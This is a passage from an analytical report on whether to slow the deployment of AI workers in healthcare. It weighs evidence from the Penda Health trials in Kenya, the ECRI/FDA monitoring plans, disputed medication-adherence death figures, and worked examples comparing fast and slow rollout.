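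These critics were talking about different systems. ECRI's contract covers medical devices, most of which advise a professional, while Topol meant consumer chatbots and Whyte meant an AI worker. Some of them also have an interest in the outcome. The FDA is paying ECRI to build the monitoring that Schabacker says is missing, and Whyte's association represents doctors, whose work AI prescribing could replace. Topol calls himself an AI optimist, so dislike of the technology is unlikely to explain his criticism.

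On the other side, Munjal Shah of Hippocratic AI and Matt Pavelle, joint chief executive of Doctronic, argue that AI workers reach patients who would otherwise go without care, though both men sell AI workers. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank that favours market-based health policy, accepts that tests before release are not enough. But it warns against delaying useful devices and proposes low-cost surveillance of the riskiest ones after release.

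### Whether checks grow as fast as contacts

Contacts have grown quickly. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) reports that American doctors, hospitals and insurers are adopting AI much faster than they adopted electronic records, which became common only after a federal push with financial incentives.

Public monitoring started late. ECRI opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Under its FDA contract, it will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of their data. If those months begin after recruitment ends, the first full results can't appear before spring 2028. By December 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and many AI workers don't count as devices.

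Vendors can answer that automated rating software can score every call, so the number of checks rises with the number of calls at little extra cost. That would refute the premise if the software reliably caught failures, and a study in Kenya gives some evidence on how well it judges calls.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave half its clinicians AI Consult. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the patient's record while the clinician fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but makes every decision, so AI Consult is an advising tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, and most of the rest for Penda.

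Independent physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool. When GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, rated the visits, the reductions were 22% and 19%. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors that the physicians missed, or it may have favoured notes that another OpenAI model had helped to shape. A clinic that relied only on GPT-4.1's ratings would have correctly concluded that the tool helped, but it might have greatly overestimated the reduction in treatment errors.

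Raters therefore weaken the premise for failures visible in a transcript, such as a wrong dose, but they can't find failures that show only in what happens to the patient afterwards. Checks on patients' outcomes could also grow with volume, because the AI worker could make the follow-up calls itself, though someone would have to look up the patients who didn't answer. Few vendors seem to check outcomes this way, although the technology allows it.

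### Whether existing checks miss too much

The evidence for this premise is strong. Drug agencies hear of only a small share of side effects, and three-quarters of the physicians in Ratwani's simulations missed an error in an AI-written draft.

A small check by the organisation that runs a system can also make it look safer than a larger check by outsiders would. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. In a later trial, an expert panel rated 1,000 of the newer version's red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 clearly so. The two checks covered different versions and selected cases differently, so the early advice may really have been safer. But if 1.1% of it had been clearly unsafe, an audit of 99 cases would still have had about a one in three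 chance of finding no unsafe advice.

Doctronic's figures also fell once outsiders could compare them with results from patients. According to Nolan, the company claimed in January 2026 that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the system's first five months in Utah, the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, though the two figures may cover different kinds of decision.

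The main objection to this premise is that human errors also go unrecorded. Korom and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how many. They report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits in which clinicians used it, or 5.5 per 100 visits. Since that was a 16% reduction, clinicians without the tool must have made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits (5.5 ÷ 0.16). The same calculation for treatment errors gives about 55%.

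Few of these errors would have been found if the researchers hadn't asked physicians to review the notes. In follow-up calls, only 4.3% of the patients whose clinicians worked without the tool said they weren't feeling better. The reviewers were probably strict, and most of the errors probably did little harm, but a clinic that waited for complaints would have learned almost nothing about its staff's errors.

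Hospitals should therefore measure people and AI workers by the same standard, as the Penda researchers did. But unrecorded human errors don't make an AI worker's failures easier to find, and a fault shared across AI workers reaches far more patients than one clinician's bad habit. The premise holds for both kinds of worker, so by itself it is a reason to monitor both better rather than to prefer people.

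### Whether the harm outweighs the benefit

Shah argues that without AI callers, patients would often get no call at all. He describes a hospital group with 1,700 patients who were overdue for a scan to check for lung nodules and had not responded to texts, letters and messages. "These were people we gave up on," he said at the summit described by Becker's Healthcare and Hippocratic AI. The company's AI worker phoned them and re-engaged 249, one of whom turned out to have cancer and began treatment.

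If the call led to an earlier diagnosis, the AI worker may have helped that patient a great deal. But the story comes from a promotional paper, and there was no comparison group, so some of the 249 might have come back without a call. The story also leaves out the patients whose scans raised false alarms and led to unnecessary tests.

For many calls, too, the alternative is something other than no care. The same paper describes an AI worker that persuaded 464 patients to stop using outside pharmacies for specialty medicines and return to the hospital group's own pharmacy, which was worth $1.5 million in recurring margin. Those patients already had their medicines, so if some of them missed a dose because of the switch, Shah's comparison with no care would not justify it.

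Consumer chatbots are a mixed case because some people who ask one about a symptom would otherwise have waited weeks for an appointment, while others would have phoned a nurse that day. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) cites a survey in which 38% of respondents faced long waits for appointments and 24% found it hard to book one at all.

After its first study, Penda ran a randomised trial, which can replace such guesses with a measured comparison. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, 2026). Clinical officers have three years of training and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed up almost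 all of them within 14 days.

The documented care improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. The tool cost about four cents per patient, less than it saved on antibiotics.

The tool did not clearly improve patients' health. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included outcomes such as death or symptoms that didn't go away. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because clinicians with the tool saw almost three-quarters of the patients at the largest clinic and 13% at another.

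Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit within 14 days is probably modest. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

The trial is also weak evidence of safety. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and reviewers linked none of these events to the AI. By the rule of three, the tool could still cause a serious event in up to about one in 1,600 patients. Alastair Denniston, another author, said in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". But according to the paper, the lack of a difference in rare harms does not prove equal safety.

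AI Consult also had a clinician between it and the patient, but the clinicians did not filter its advice reliably. They fully followed only 19.5% of the 1,000 red warnings that the panel reviewed, although the panel rated almost 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28% of cases. An AI worker would have acted on all the advice, including the good advice that clinicians ignored and any that was bad.

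Evidence on chatbots that advise patients directly is less favourable. In the Oxford trial with invented medical problems, also published in Nature Medicine in 2026, people given a chatbot chose the right next step no more often than a control group who looked for help in their usual way. Ranji concludes from this and related research that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage at present. The trial used older models, but it shows that a model's medical knowledge doesn't automatically benefit the person who consults it.

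Neither trial measured the benefit that Shah claims, which is care for people who would otherwise get none. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who took no part in the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that timely access is where AI may have its biggest impact. Nobody can yet say whether that benefit exceeds the harm, because companies haven't published the number of patients harmed or a fair comparison with patients they didn't call.

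### Where the figure of 125,000 deaths comes from

Pavelle measures the harm from delay in deaths. He told Fierce Healthcare that patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed account for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and cost the health system $100 billion. He attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription.

The number of deaths may not come from any study. Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who co-founded a company that encourages patients to take their medicines, tried to find its source. In KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022), she describes how each paper cited another, until she reached a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report on US deaths, which doesn't contain the figure. The report draws on death certificates, where failure to take medicine isn't an accepted cause of death.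 Firlik used the number in her pitch to investors anyway, and suspects the true number may be higher.

Other sources disagree about where the figure came from and what it covers. The American Heart Association's *Medication Adherence and CVD Fact Sheet* attributes it to the National Council on Patient Information and Education, while Pharmacy Times' *Does taking prescription medication as prescribed make a difference* attributes it to the National Consumers League. HCPLive's *Why getting patients to take cardiac medications is a challenge* quotes cardiologists who apply the same figure of 125,000 to cardiovascular disease alone.

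One estimate with a known method is much lower, but it covers only deaths from coronary heart disease. Thompson, Wang and colleagues (2005), in *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States*, used a model to attribute 37,000 of these deaths a year to poor use of medicines for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They assumed that half of all patients take their medicines poorly. One of the five authors worked for the drug company Sanofi-Aventis.

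Any such estimate is difficult because people who take their pills reliably differ from people who don't. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy* (Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman) cites an analysis of eight trials in which patients who reliably took a placebo had 44% lower mortality than those who didn't. The placebo can't explain this, so the reliable patients probably looked after themselves better in other ways. A researcher who simply compared the death rates of reliable and unreliable patients would wrongly credit the medicine with that difference.

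The $100 billion estimate is also uncertain. Pharmacy Times' *What is the True Cost of Medication Nonadherence?* (2018) reports that a 2012 review gave a range of $100 billion to $289 billion, based on studies from the 2000s. Researchers who later estimated the cost of poorly used medicines complained that people often present such totals as the cost of patients not taking their pills, when wrong prescriptions and other problems contribute too.

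An AI worker that renews prescriptions could prevent only some of these deaths. Pavelle's "friction" includes medicines that patients can't afford, and Scialli and colleagues list side effects and doubts about the benefit among the common reasons for stopping. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so on Pavelle's figures friction would cause about 375 deaths a year there. If AI renewals prevented a tenth of them, a year's delay would result in about 38 more deaths. If the true national total were a tenth of 125,000, the delay would result in about four.

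Doctronic's founders had expected tens of thousands of patients in Utah in the first year, but in October physicians were still approving every prescription renewal. Whether that caution was worthwhile depends partly on a figure that nobody can trace to its source.

### Whether slower deployment would reduce harm

Rare failures take longer to show up in a small deployment, so a slow start can leave a fault in place for longer. The example below uses the same invented fault as before, which harms one patient in 100,000. Staff need three reports to suspect it, 5% of harms lead to a report, and the repair takes another 60 days. One vendor starts with a million calls a day, while the other starts with 100,000 and expands to a million only after the repair.

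| | Starts with 1,000,000 calls a day | Starts with 100,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fault repaired after | 66 days | 120 days |
| People harmed by the fault | 660 | 120 |
| Calls made in the first 120 days | 120 million | 12 million |

The slow start spares 540 people but means 108 million fewer calls. If the calls prevent more than one injury per 200,000 calls, the missing calls would have prevented more than 540 injuries, and the slow start does more harm than good. If a nurse would have made the calls just as well, the AI worker prevents no additional injuries and the slow start is clearly better. The answer to this premise therefore depends on what patients would have instead of the AI worker.

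Updates are a much easier case because the old version can keep taking calls. Suppose an update harms one patient in 1,000 and the vendor needs two days to withdraw it after the third report. If all million daily calls use the new version, it harms about 2,060 people. If only a tenth of them do, it harms about 260, and no patient goes without a call. Patients wait longer for any improvement in the update, but that is usually a minor drawback. The calculation assumes that harm appears soon after the call, and detecting delayed harm would take a longer test.

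Supporters of fast deployment also argue that nobody builds monitoring until there is something to monitor. ECRI's FDA contract fits this pattern, and so do the problems that Hippocratic AI discovered only in live use. These included background television, patients whose coughing or crying contradicted their words, and the system's inconsistent pronunciation of drug names.

These examples support testing in live use, but that testing doesn't require millions of calls. Television noise disrupted 25% of calls, so a dozen random calls would have had a 97% chance of including at least one disrupted call. A company can find common faults like this with a few hundred patients and expand afterwards. Only rare faults require a large deployment to detect, and even then the company learns of them only if someone follows up with the patients.

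Paragon's proposal tries to avoid delay by concentrating surveillance on devices that could seriously harm patients and can give different answers to the same input. Some of these devices would be retested on the maker's original test data, at intervals that grow longer while the results stay stable. For others, hospitals would pool figures on errors and safety events, so a problem too rare for one hospital to notice could show up in the combined data.

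The shared figures would fill a gap, but repeating old tests reveals changes in the device, not in the patients. The focus on varying answers is also too narrow, because it would miss a system that always records a swollen calf as "normal soreness". Finally, participation would be voluntary. Paragon expects fear of lawsuits to persuade makers to join, but a maker might also fear that the shared data would help someone sue it.

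Hospitals can prevent some harm without slowing deployment. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Schabacker advised hospitals to agree on how they will notice that a device is going wrong and who has the authority to switch it off. If such preparation halved the 60-day correction delay in the example, the fast vendor's fault would harm 360 people instead of 660, without reducing the number of calls handled.

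### Which premises hold for which work

The case for slowing deployment is weakest for AI workers that book appointments and give directions. Software can compare a booking with the hospital's schedule, so checks can keep pace with calls, and most mistakes do little damage.

When a hospital uses AI to call patients whom nobody would otherwise have phoned, its checks probably don't keep up with the calls and miss many failures, but making fewer calls wouldn't necessarily help. The hospital should test updates to the AI on a small share of calls and look up what happened to the patients. The case for starting slowly is much stronger if AI calls replace nurses' calls, because patients lose a service that already worked.

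For prescriptions, the answer depends on the drug. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may be worse off after a long wait than with an imperfect check. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill, and data from a few hundred patients on many different drugs reveal little about that risk. For acne creams, a wrong renewal or a long wait would do little harm.

In teaching, all four premises can hold at once. Practice scores rose while learning fell in the Turkish experiment, and pupils who wait for an AI tutor usually still have a teacher. The exception is a pupil who already uses an ordinary chatbot that gives answers on demand. A tutor that gives hints may be better for that pupil from the first day.

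The case for putting AI workers on dispatch centres' non-emergency lines depends on how long callers wait for a person. If the wait is 25 minutes, an AI worker that transfers most emergencies at once may save lives even if it misses a few. If a dispatcher would have answered within a minute, nothing offsets those missed emergencies, and the centre has good reason to delay deployment until it can match closed AI calls with later 911 calls.
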